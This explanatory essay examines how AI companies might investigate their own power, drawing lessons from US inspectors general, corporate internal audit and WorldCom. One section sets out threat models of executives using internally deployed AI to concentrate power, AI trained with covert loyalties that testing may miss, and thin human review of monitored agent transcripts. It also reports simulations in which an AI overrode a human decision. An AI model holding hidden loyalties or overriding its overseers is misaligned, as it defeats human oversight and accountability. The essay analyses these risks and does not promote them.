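# Inspectors General, Internal Audit, Internal Affairs and Meta's Oversight Board as Models for AI Companies Investigating Themselves

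## What self-investigation is and what independence requires

An organisation investigates itself when people it employs, funds or appoints examine its conduct or power. Governments, listed companies and police forces all do this. AI companies have begun to do it too, by paying staff to study how powerful AI affects jobs, security and politics, including the effects of the companies' own power. In every such arrangement, the people who know enough to investigate depend on the people they investigate.

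Four older institutions have dealt with that dependence in different ways. An inspector general is a statutory official inside a US government agency who audits and investigates the agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Internal audit is a company unit that checks risk management and controls and reports its findings to the board, usually through an audit committee of independent directors. An internal affairs unit investigates complaints against officers in its own police force. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post, and funds it through a trust.

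### Why organisations investigate themselves, and why outsiders doubt them

The usual justification for self-investigation is access to information. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened a research division called the Anthropic Institute in March 2026, it said the division's value came from "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". *Frontier* systems are the most capable of their day. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the same gap from the regulator's side. Regulators can learn about a product on the market from user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by rivals, but for a system used only inside a company, they depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

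Investigators inside a company have expertise and speed as well as access. Staff who trained a model know where its logs are and what an odd result means, and they can look into it the same afternoon. In the institute's research agenda, Anthropic (2026) contrasted AI capabilities that can advance in months with regulatory responses that take years. Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* adds that developers' warnings are easier to believe because, as members of the industry, they have some incentive not to raise false alarms. That reasoning does not extend to reassurances. When a company's own researchers report that all is well, the finding also serves the company's interest, and a reader cannot tell whether the evidence or the interest produced it.

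Outsiders doubt such findings because the investigated party controls the investigator's job, the money for the work, the records and the decision to publish. Even without being threatened, a researcher with unvested shares can work out which questions will make the next pay review difficult. Commercial caution has a similar effect because, as Leicht notes, safety research can reveal internal methods and usage data can show competitors where a market is vulnerable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI, and doubted that civilisation would find it easy to restrain the technology when the prize is so great. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) took the essay to mean that the leaders of AI companies will feel tempted to play down risks and hide warning signs.

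### The six conditions of independence

National audit offices, which check how governments spend public money, have set out in unusual detail what an investigator needs. Their international association, INTOSAI, calls them supreme audit institutions, or SAIs. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (INTOSAI, 2007) lists eight principles, among them secure tenure for the heads of audit offices, unrestricted access to information, and freedom over the content and timing of reports. INTOSAI presents these principles as an ideal. They are harder for an in-house unit to meet than for an audit office, which stands outside the ministries it audits. For investigators in general, the principles amount to six questions.

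An investigator's independence depends partly on who appoints and removes them. A long fixed term and a demanding dismissal procedure let an investigator anger people without being easily removed. A watchdog loses this protection when a new minister replaces its head within months of taking office.

Control of the budget can also undermine a unit's independence, but less visibly. IDI, a body that supports audit offices, describes financial independence as being able to apply directly to parliament for funds and spend them freely during the year. A unit loses this independence when it criticises an executive's division and that executive halves its staff in the next budget round.

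An investigator's freedom to choose its subjects matters as much as its freedom to reach conclusions. IDI says audit offices should draw up their own programme of audits. An investigator loses this freedom when its funder chooses the topics and excludes itself. Paying outsiders does not by itself solve the problem. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), Anthropic committed $200 million to external research on the economic effects of AI, but it also chose the five areas that the fund will favour.

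An investigator also needs direct access to evidence, which it lacks when it has to work from summaries that the investigated party wrote. Regulators of AI are largely in that position. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California's SB 53 law requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and submit quarterly summaries of the assessments, but does not specify what information about that use they must disclose.

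Publication covers whether a finding appears, when, and in what words. In July 2026 Anthropic published a 14,000-word post about simulations in which its AI overrode a human decision. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that the post did not mention that the human was a fictional version of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose name appeared only in the transcripts. The omission is small and may have had an innocent reason, but readers cannot judge whether it did, because the company controlled what was written about its own chief executive.

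The last condition is that someone must respond to the investigator's findings. INTOSAI asks for effective follow-up on an auditor's recommendations, and this condition is not met when the board files a report away and nobody has to answer it. Much depends on whether the investigator can report directly to an outside overseer, meaning a body that the leadership under investigation does not control, because otherwise the duty to respond falls on the people with the most to lose from responding.

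### Independence on paper and in practice

An organisation can write all six conditions into a charter and still have a compliant investigator. The rules provide formal independence, but independence in practice is how far the investigator works without interference and without adjusting the work to suit those in power.

Political scientists have measured the gap in government regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, score formal independence from items such as the length of the head's term, the procedure for dismissal, the source of the budget and the conditions under which politicians can overturn decisions. For independence in practice they look at how often people move between the agency and politics, how frequent the contacts are and who influences the budget. Across 16 European regulators the two scores had little to do with each other.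 The line of best fit was

practical independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence,

with a standard error of 0.43 on the slope, and formal scores accounted for about 5% of the variation. Germany's financial regulator turned out more independent than its rules suggested, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong rules and little independence to show for them. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the real thing.

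But sixteen cases are few, and the estimate is so imprecise that it fits either no relationship or a strong one. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) covered agencies in seven sectors and 17 Western European countries with a cruder measure. It counted how often a change of government led to a change at the top of the agency within six months, and how quickly chief executives turned over in general. By this measure, formal independence was an important determinant of actual independence, as were the rule of law and the number of veto players, meaning actors who must agree to a change. The measure wrongly counts a head who keeps the job by pleasing the minister as independent, but the result is enough to reject the idea that formal rules have no effect.

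The finding about veto players should worry anyone drafting a company charter. A minister who wants to punish a regulator may need a coalition partner, a parliamentary majority and a favourable court, whereas a chief executive may be able to reorganise a research team without anyone else's agreement. If the European results apply to firms at all, the same wording will protect an investigator less in a company where one small group can rewrite it.

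### Past acts and continuing conditions

Much self-investigation concerns an act, such as an officer hitting a suspect or a manager approving a false invoice. An event sets off such an inquiry, and there is often a complainant. Investigators have a limited set of records to examine and a rule to compare the conduct against, and the inquiry has an end.

Research into a company's power examines an ongoing condition, so it may have no complaint or violation to start from. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that power could build up inside an AI company without any warning visible from outside, and that an executive's misuse of AI might start as harmless mission creep. No one files a complaint about a gradual change, and there may be no violation to find, since a large market share and effective lobbying are normally lawful.

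This changes how much each of the six conditions matters. Because no complaint triggers the research, whoever picks the subjects decides whether it happens at all. A single release of documents may settle what happened on a particular night, but tracking a trend requires the same data every year and funding for as long as the work continues. The results are also a matter of degree, so leaders can dispute or ignore them more easily than a finding that somebody broke a rule.

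### The company's own power

An AI developer's power consists of its market position, its influence on policy and opinion, and its leaders' control over what its models do and for whom.

Market position includes a technical lead as well as customers and revenue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an expectation within the industry that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could grow into a lasting one.

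AI companies influence policy through lobbying and expert advice. When Anthropic announced its institute, it also said it was expanding its public policy team and opening its first office in Washington. AI companies can also influence opinion through their products. In the essay that Axios reported, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, noting that some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users and could use their products to "brainwash" them. In a later interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power that a few company leaders had acquired "almost by accident".

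Leaders' control over the models is the least familiar part. It depends on internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The argument that this could concentrate power in a few people is that leaders would need fewer staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems do the work and follow the instructions of whoever runs the company, that check weakens, and so does the paper trail that human intermediaries leave.

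The strongest systems exist first inside the company, and a chief executive could also cite security to restrict access to a small circle. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives an idea of the difference between public and private models. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

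The gap could widen quickly if the internal systems speed up research. In a rough calculation, Stix and colleagues suppose that better algorithms normally triple efficiency each year, so that the same performance needs a third of the computing power a year later. If internal AI raised the yearly gain to ninefold, an ordinary year's progress would take half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3. These gains come from software, so they require no new data centres that outsiders could notice.

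Forethought also warns of secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced most engineers with obedient AI could direct it to train the next generation of AI to serve the chief executive covertly, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors. Testing might not reveal these loyalties, especially if the company is technically far ahead of its overseers.

Staffing has already changed quickly. According to company figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's merged code and led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about losing control to the AI itself, but these figures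 also matter for control by executives, because fewer employees see what the systems do and for whom.

Other parts of the argument remain conditional. People still set the broad direction of research at these companies and make the major decisions about training and release. Forethought's scenarios assume AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and its researchers expect pressure on developers to build systems that obey both the law and the head of the company. Having several companies of similar strength would also reduce the danger, but not remove it. Legal oversight is unsettled for now. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is an open question whether the European Union's main AI law covers internal deployment at all.

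### Why this is harder to study than outside misuse

When a company's researchers discover that criminals have used its model to break into computers, the culprits are outsiders, so the company can close their accounts, publish the case and take credit for catching them. A finding that the company itself has too much power implicates its founders, directors and investors, who fund the research. The remedies also require them to give something up, whether by lobbying less, sharing access to the best models or accepting a check on the chief executive.

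The Anthropic Institute's agenda of May 2026 fits this pattern. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute, which drew up the agenda with staff across the company and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. One of the four research areas, threats and resilience, covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and surveillance. Some questions come close to the company's own power, such as whether governments or companies should hold the means to slow a runaway acceleration of AI research, and how to run an exercise that tests the decisions of laboratory leaders and boards. No question in the agenda covers Anthropic's market share or lobbying, or what its leaders could direct its models to do for them.

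That is weak evidence of avoidance, since Anthropic describes the agenda as a living document and outsiders can study market share and lobbying from public records. But outsiders cannot study who inside the company gives instructions to its unreleased models, because the only people with that data work for the people the study would be about.

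## US federal inspectors general

Before the Inspector General Act of 1978, most American departments employed auditors and investigators in scattered units, and they often answered to the managers whose programmes they examined. The Act combined these units into a single office in each of twelve departments and agencies, led by an inspector general (IG). Congress has since extended the system to most of the government. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counts more than 70 statutory IGs, of whom the president appoints 36 with the Senate's consent.

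### The design of the office

FedLexGraph's *Inspectors General* reproduces the Act's appointment rule, which requires the president to disregard party and choose an IG solely for integrity and for ability in fields such as accounting, law or investigation. Within the agency, the IG works under the general supervision of only the agency head or the head's deputy. An agency head, such as a cabinet secretary, can ask for an inquiry or dispute its results, but neither the head nor the deputy can generally stop the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena.

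The heads of a few departments, including Defense, Justice and the Treasury, are exceptions and may halt an inquiry to protect such things as military plans or undercover operations. Congress must then be notified, so a secretary who used the exception to hide an embarrassment would draw attention to it. The rules also differ at smaller bodies, where the agency head usually appoints the IG. If a board runs the body, it can dismiss the IG only if two-thirds of its members agree in writing.

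IGs must keep the agency head and Congress informed, which they do mainly through a report every six months. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), the IG delivers the report to the agency head by the end of April or October. The head then has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to publish it, and may add comments but not edit the text.

The Act provides a faster route, the seven-day letter, for "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. The IG reports the problem to the agency head immediately, and the head must send the report to the responsible committees of Congress within seven days. In October 2019, the acting IG of the Environmental Protection Agency used a seven-day letter to complain that the administrator's chief of staff was refusing to cooperate with investigators. The administrator disputed the complaint but had to forward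 it. IGs seldom send such letters, though the prospect of one may be enough to make an agency head settle the matter first.

An IG can subpoena documents from people and organizations outside the government, such as contractors and grant recipients, and can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The IG has a separate right of access to the agency's own records. Few IGs can compel testimony, so an official who resigns before an interview can usually refuse to be interviewed.

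An IG cannot order the agency to change anything. The agency must issue a formal decision on each audit finding, and the IG's six-monthly report lists the recommendations the agency has not carried out. An IG who finds evidence of a crime refers it to the Justice Department. Any other consequence depends on whether the agency head, Congress or the public cares about the IG's findings.

### Budgets, records and reasons

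Congress has amended the Act several times, often after a president or an agency had worked around it. The original Act let the president dismiss an IG at any time and required only that the president tell Congress why. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the serving IGs on taking office in 1981 and later reappointed some of them. The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 required the president to notify both houses of Congress in writing at least 30 days before a removal. The delay gives Congress time to object and the IG time to hand over unfinished work.

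The 2008 law also addressed pressure on IGs through their budgets. The president can still propose less money than an IG requests, but the president's annual budget must show both amounts, and the IG can tell Congress if the proposed amount would substantially inhibit the office's work. The law gave IGs their own lawyers, so they no longer had to take legal advice from the agency they were investigating. It also created the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which trains IG staff, sets standards for their work and handles complaints against IGs.

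The 1978 Act gave IGs access to all records available to their agency. Until 2010 the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, handed over what the department's IG requested, but that year the bureau's lawyers began to withhold grand jury testimony, intercepted communications and certain consumer credit records. They argued that the Act's general wording did not override other statutes that restrict the disclosure of such material. The attorney general or deputy attorney general could still authorise access, and did so for particular reviews. But this meant the IG needed permission from the leaders of the department under review, and had to wait while FBI staff went through the files to decide what they could release.

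Michael Horowitz, who became the Justice Department's IG in 2012, took the dispute to Congress. Lawmakers responded by barring the department from using its 2015 funding to deny an IG timely access to records, and Horowitz reported to them that the FBI kept refusing. In July 2015 the department's own Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely agreed with the FBI about which records the IG could see.

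Congress reversed that decision in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016. An IG's right of access now overrides any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions IGs and limits their access. It took six years to restore a right that the original Act seemed to grant. Horowitz succeeded because he could report directly to a legislature that could rewrite the rule, an option that a private-sector inspector general would not have.

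Presidents could also satisfy the 30-day notice requirement with almost no explanation. When Barack Obama in 2009 and Donald Trump in 2020 each dismissed an IG, they wrote little more than that they no longer had the fullest confidence in the official. In December 2022 Congress therefore required a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". It also restricted who could fill a vacancy. Anyone the president designates as acting IG must have significant experience as an IG or as a senior member of an IG's staff, according to American Oversight's *A Bill to Abolish Watchdog Group Is Making Its Way Through Congress* (2026). In 2020 Trump had dismissed the State Department's IG and replaced him with a political appointee from elsewhere in the department.

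### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 IGs. They learned of it from two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the lawsuit that followed. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received neither the 30 days' notice nor the reasons that the law required.

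CIGIE's chair wrote to the White House personnel office that the dismissals were legally insufficient. The top Republican and top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Trump to supply the notice and reasons immediately. CBS News reported that they had received no response by the following September.

The dismissals continued after January, and the Partnership for Public Service counted 22 by the first anniversary, with more than half of the posts vacant. The advocacy group Public Citizen says that several removals closely followed reports critical of the administration. In February 2025, Trump dismissed the IG of the foreign aid agency USAID one day after that office publicly warned that the administration's aid freeze was leaving food to spoil. The timing does not prove the motive. The duty to give case-specific reasons exists partly to settle that question, and without those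 reasons nobody outside the White House can tell which removals were reprisals.

Eight of the IGs dismissed in January sued, including those of the Defense, State and Veterans Affairs departments. They asked the court to declare the removals ineffective, stop the government from obstructing their work and award back pay. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them.

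A court will normally order an official's reinstatement only if the dismissal causes irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot make good later. The Act entitles Congress to 30 days' warning and an explanation, but it does not entitle IGs to keep their jobs, so the violation deprived the plaintiffs of a month in office. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported that Reyes held that being unable to perform their duties for 30 days was not irreparable harm. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress the required letter and dismissed them again a month later. At a hearing in March, she had also raised the possibility that he would put them on leave in the meantime.

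The court assessed the harm to the eight officials, although the notice requirement exists mainly for Congress's benefit. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the IGs, but neither house sued over the missing notice. The Senate also confirmed some of Trump's replacements, including Cheryl Mason at Veterans Affairs, who had been a senior adviser to the secretary she was now responsible for investigating. A rule that Congress must enforce protects an IG only while Congress is willing to penalize the president for breaking it, for instance by refusing to confirm a successor.

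Reyes paused the case without deciding on back pay because the Supreme Court was about to rule on the president's power to dismiss other officials. She resumed it in July 2026 and ordered both sides to prepare to seek judgment, but the court had made no award by late that month. Back pay would not reopen an investigation that stopped when the IGs left. A president who knows that money is the only likely penalty can accept that cost to remove an investigator, especially since taxpayers would pay it.

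### The argument for presidential control

The White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*. It made no case against any of them individually. Government lawyers made the more serious argument that limits on removing IGs conflict with the president's constitutional authority over the executive branch. Voters elect the president to run that branch. If the president cannot dismiss an unelected official who can open investigations, demand records and brief the president's opponents in Congress, then no one the voters elected is answerable for that official's conduct.

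The Supreme Court accepted a general form of this argument on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that Congress may not restrict the president to dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission for cause, such as neglect of duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in a single president, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises that power. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

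The Slaughter decision affects IGs less directly than it may seem. The Act never limited the grounds for dismissing presidentially appointed IGs, and Reyes had called the president's authority to dismiss them undisputed. The Act requires notice and an explanation, which delay a dismissal without preventing it. Slaughter did not address that kind of rule. The Court also identified executive power with regulating, judging or suing private parties, whereas IGs work mostly on the government's own programmes, although they do subpoena contractors.

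A president who can dismiss IGs for any reason might still have to tell Congress why. The best reason for giving the president that power is accountability to voters, which is also a reason to make its use public. But Slaughter makes it much harder to defend the obvious way of strengthening the Act, which is to let the president dismiss an IG only for cause. Supporters of that rule would probably have to argue that an IG is an inferior officer, an official who works under someone below the president, because the Court left open how far Congress may protect such officers from dismissal.

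### Who investigates the investigators

IGs have considerable power over other people's careers, and some abuse it or mismanage their offices. CIGIE's Integrity Committee handles complaints against IGs and their senior staff. Its members are mostly IGs, plus one representative each from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. When the committee decides to investigate, it asks another IG's office to do it and then writes its own final report. Whoever appointed the accused receives the report and decides how to respond. For the most prominent IGs, that is the president.

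The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found this system slow and poorly documented. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) covers October 2020 to March 2025, when the committee received 16,245 complaints and completed 15 investigations. One programme manager chose the 460 complaints that went forward as cases. The committee's standards called for a lawyer to check the complaints the manager set aside as frivolous, but its chair dropped this check in January 2021 without recording the decision.

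GAO estimated from a representative sample of 79 cases that 76% missed at least one requirement for timely handling. Outside agencies caused some of the delay. In about half of the cases that missed a requirement, the Justice Department or another agency outside CIGIE took more than the permitted seven working days to decide whether the case should go to the committee. In nearly half, the committee's lawyers did not write their analysis at least a week before the meeting, sometimes because the chair had allowed them to give it orally.

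GAO also examined five completed investigations, too few to generalize from. They took between 427 and 1,246 days, though the legal limit is 150. The investigating offices failed to send the committee 37 of 90 monthly progress reports, and committee officials said they could not force the offices to comply. In four of the five investigations, the committee's final report differed from the investigating office's findings without adequately explaining why. In one of those four, investigators had concluded that an official probably abused their authority, and the committee rejected the finding without giving a reason.

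These are familiar weaknesses of peers investigating peers. An IG's office has little to gain from spending two years investigating an IG elsewhere in government, so the committee has to rely on the office's goodwill. GAO's evidence does not show whether the committee protected guilty IGs. But some cases took years, which left IGs under suspicion in powerful posts and delayed clearing those who were innocent.

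Oversight by peers at least keeps the president's staff out of the inquiry, but that protection has come under pressure in two ways, the first of which is financial. CIGIE gets most of its funds from contributions by its 74 member offices, which go into an account that does not expire at the end of the year. According to GAO, the account held $23.8 million at the start of fiscal year 2025, well above CIGIE's annual operating budget of $15 million. In principle, this gave the council unusual financial independence.

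A federal body cannot spend even money it already holds until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, releases it. In September 2025 the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) told Congress that OMB had decided to release none of its money for the coming fiscal year. *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, a piece by the advocacy group CREW, says that the decision left the council unable to train staff or run Oversight.gov, the public archive of IG reports. OMB could therefore shut the council down without asking Congress to cut its funding. CIGIE was operating again by March 2026, when its executive director presented its annual report.

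The other pressure comes from Congress. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee (2026), which had asked for GAO's review, wrote in July 2026 that they were considering whether to take investigations of IGs away from CIGIE. A more drastic bill, H.R. 9725, followed within weeks. It would abolish CIGIE and transfer its responsibilities to OMB. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, reported that supporters cited GAO's findings. The committee approved the bill shortly before the August recess, but by 24 September the House had not scheduled a vote.

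GAO's evidence supports reforming the Integrity Committee much more than it supports this bill. GAO made eight recommendations, such as restoring the lawyer's check and enforcing the monthly reports. CIGIE accepted them all, and none involved OMB. A coalition of nonprofits strongly opposed the bill in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). Under the bill, OMB, which had withheld CIGIE's money, would take over CIGIE's role in overseeing IGs, and a president who wanted to discredit an IG could send a complaint to a friendlier office. Faster investigations would help only if IGs could still trust that a critical report would not trigger one.

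### What happened to the work

IG offices still produced unwelcome findings after the removals. One of the most prominent concerned Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. In March 2025 Hegseth described a coming strike in Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal, to which another official had accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic*. After the magazine published the messages, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its senior Democrat asked the Pentagon's IG office to investigate. Trump had dismissed the office's head two months earlier, so an acting IG, Steven Stebbins, opened the inquiry in April.

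Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. He supplied only a few of the messages, so the investigators had to take much of the text from *The Atlantic*. The office sent its report to Congress in December and released a public version the same week. As PBS reported, the IG found that Hegseth had put troops at risk by sharing sensitive plans on his personal phone. The report also found that he had broken department policy. Hegseth called the report a total exoneration.

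In this case, an IG's office investigated the head of its own department and got the result to Congress and the public, but it relied heavily on others. The conduct came to light because a journalist was accidentally included in the chat, and senators from both parties made the inquiry hard to refuse. Without the magazine's copy of the messages, the investigators would have had a much less complete record. The duty to respond was weaker still, because the person whose conduct was most at issue was the head of the department.

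The Education Department's acting IG, René Rocque, told Congress that officials were stonewalling an inquiry into the effects of staff cuts. Trump later replaced Rocque, which the 2022 law allowed because the replacement already worked in an IG's office. The law's experience requirement kept out an unqualified outsider, but it did not protect the acting IG who had complained.

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, compared the number of reports that IG offices in cabinet departments issued between October 2025 and March 2026 with their average from 2020 to 2024. The average office published 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. The Education Department's office issued 66% fewer audit reports, while two departments' offices issued more than before.

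Staffing fell as well. By May 2026 the average cabinet department's IG office was 19% smaller than in December 2024. The three offices with the deepest staff cuts also had the largest falls in investigative reports:

| Department | Change in IG staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

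Congress did not order these staff reductions. Government Executive (2026) notes that Congress rejected many of the large cuts Trump requested for fiscal year 2026, and the Partnership says that Congress has on average declined to cut IG funding since 2024. Staff left because the administration was shrinking the civil service. An IG's office can therefore lose a fifth of its staff even when Congress preserves its budget.

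The figures do not isolate the effect of removing the IGs. A government shutdown took up 43 of the 182 days in the later period and could alone account for much of the average decline. Staff cuts would have reduced output even under the old IGs. A count also gives a report on one clinic the same weight as a report on a whole department. The Homeland Security Department's IG was not removed in January 2025, yet one of that office's semiannual reports reached the public about five months after the legal deadline, partly because of shutdowns. A cautious reading is that IG offices did less in the year after the removals, probably in part because they lost staff.

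It is harder to establish whether the remaining work became less independent. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* interviewed 11 current and former staff who said that some new IGs had promoted the president and his appointees in ways that violated their offices' independence. Such accounts can reveal pressure that never appears in a report, but people who left unhappily may not be typical. Government Executive's *Inspectors General* quotes an acting IG who called this "the best time" to work in the field because of the government's focus on fraud. Both accounts could be accurate, since an administration may welcome investigations of dishonest contractors and benefit claimants while discouraging inquiries into its own appointees.

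For the same reason, the sums that IGs save don't measure their independence. National Law Review's *Strengthening Accountability* (2026) reports that IGs identified nearly $66 billion in potential savings in fiscal year 2025, the year Trump dismissed many of them. Some of those savings came from work that began long before the dismissals, and some depend on agencies accepting recommendations they may still reject. More importantly, many of the inquiries that most need independence, such as the one into Hegseth's messages, save no money and so add nothing to the total.

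Dividing the savings by the office's cost makes the problem worse. Suppose an office spends $100 million a year and identifies $1 billion in savings, or $10 for every dollar spent. If it drops inquiries into senior officials that would have cost $20 million and saved nothing, its return rises to $12.50.

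## Corporate internal audit and the audit committee

An inspector general who is losing a dispute with an agency head can go to Congress, and a company's internal auditors can go to the board's audit committee. The committee's members can overrule the chief executive together with the rest of the board. But they serve the company and its shareholders, and they seldom have to tell the public what the auditors tell them.

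### The three lines

Banks and many other large companies divide the control of risk into three "lines", following a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line is the managers and staff who serve customers and run the day-to-day controls. The second is specialists in areas such as risk and compliance, who monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two.

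For example, a bank branch must get a customer's signature before opening an account, and the branch manager is responsible for making sure it does. Compliance staff track complaints and missing signatures across all branches. Auditors then check a sample of new accounts for signatures and assess whether the compliance staff would have noticed any that were missing.

In the IIA's view, second-line staff are never fully independent, whoever they report to, because their advice informs management's decisions. Auditors protect their independence by not making management decisions. They also don't give assurance on any activity they recently ran, because they would be reviewing their own work.

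Companies often blur this boundary by giving the chief auditor some compliance or risk duties. The IIA revised its model in July 2026 but kept the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). It still accepts such double roles if the company adds safeguards. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to audit's independence when the second and third lines share duties. But they were judging their own independence, which few people in any job consider compromised.

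### Two reporting lines

A chief auditor usually reports *functionally* to the board or its audit committee and *administratively* to a senior executive. Under the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and the resources for it, receives the reports and meets the auditor without management in the room. The executive handles matters such as expenses, leave and office systems. The split is meant to stop executives from dismissing an auditor who criticises them or choosing what the auditor examines.

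The split is imperfect because an executive with only administrative duties may still write the first draft of an appraisal, suggest a bonus or take six months to approve a new hire. IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, partly recognise the problem with pay by listing an audit department's remuneration plan among the documents that can show it is protecting its staff's objectivity. Chief auditors must also tell the board if anything impairs their own objectivity, or appears to.

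The board's approval matters most in deciding which subjects internal audit examines. According to a summary of the Standards by Medway Council, an English local authority, the board approves the internal audit charter, which sets the scope and types of audit work. A chief executive who wants to keep a subject off limits should therefore have to persuade directors to exclude it, and the exclusion leaves a record.

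The IIA can set rules for auditors but not for directors. Its Standards describe the support that auditors need from boards and executives as "essential conditions", and its *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) explains how auditors can ask for it. The guide refers them to a slide presentation that takes a busy board 15 minutes or less, and it has a section on what happens when the parties agree not to meet an essential condition. Auditors who cannot follow the Standards must document the departure and its effects. A chief auditor at an unregulated company has whatever protections the directors accept, whereas an inspector general's protections come from a statute that the agency head cannot waive.

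Auditors' career plans can also undermine their independence. Some companies rotate promising staff through internal audit on the way to management jobs, which teaches future managers how the business works and brings operational knowledge into the audit team. Under the Standards, auditors should not examine an activity for which they were recently responsible. This rule protects against loyalty to a former job, but it doesn't remove the incentive for an auditor who hopes to join the sales division next year to go easy on that division.

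### WorldCom

WorldCom, then one of the largest American telephone companies, shows what internal auditors can achieve when they have a reporting line to the audit committee. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, worked under the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, but could also report to the committee. Her department mostly reviewed how well operations ran and left the financial accounts largely to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen.

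That spring her team reviewed the company's capital spending and found large amounts that nobody could properly explain. They were line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry its calls. Accounting rules treat such fees as an ordinary expense, which a company deducts from profit immediately. Sullivan's staff had recorded them as investments, whose cost a company deducts over many years. A company that spreads $100 million of fees over ten years deducts only $10 million in the first year and overstates that year's profit by $90 million.

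Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and her team kept searching the ledgers. She also took the evidence to KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen. The committee gave Sullivan a chance to justify the entries, but his explanation satisfied neither the committee nor KPMG. The board dismissed him, and on 25 June WorldCom announced that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses. It filed for bankruptcy the next month, and Sullivan later pleaded guilty to fraud.

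Cooper succeeded by bypassing her boss, and a charter can't guarantee that an auditor will have the courage to do that. She also had advantages that other investigators may lack. Her team could get into the ledgers without Sullivan's help, and the new accounting firm had no earlier approval of the entries to defend. Most importantly, an accounting rule settled the dispute, so the directors only had to decide whether telephone charges counted as an investment, not whether Sullivan's strategy was wise.

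### What the law requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. The Act requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent and bars members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company on top of their pay as directors. The committee, rather than management, appoints, pays and oversees the outside accounting firm. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. It must also set up a way for employees to complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting or auditing.

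The Act does much less for internal auditors. It gives the committee no power to appoint or dismiss the head of internal audit, and it does not require a company to employ internal auditors at all. The complaint procedure is also narrow. It would not cover an employee's complaint that the chief executive was using the company's technology for private ends unless the matter involved the accounts or the controls over them. A company can choose to accept a wider range of complaints, but it can later reverse that choice.

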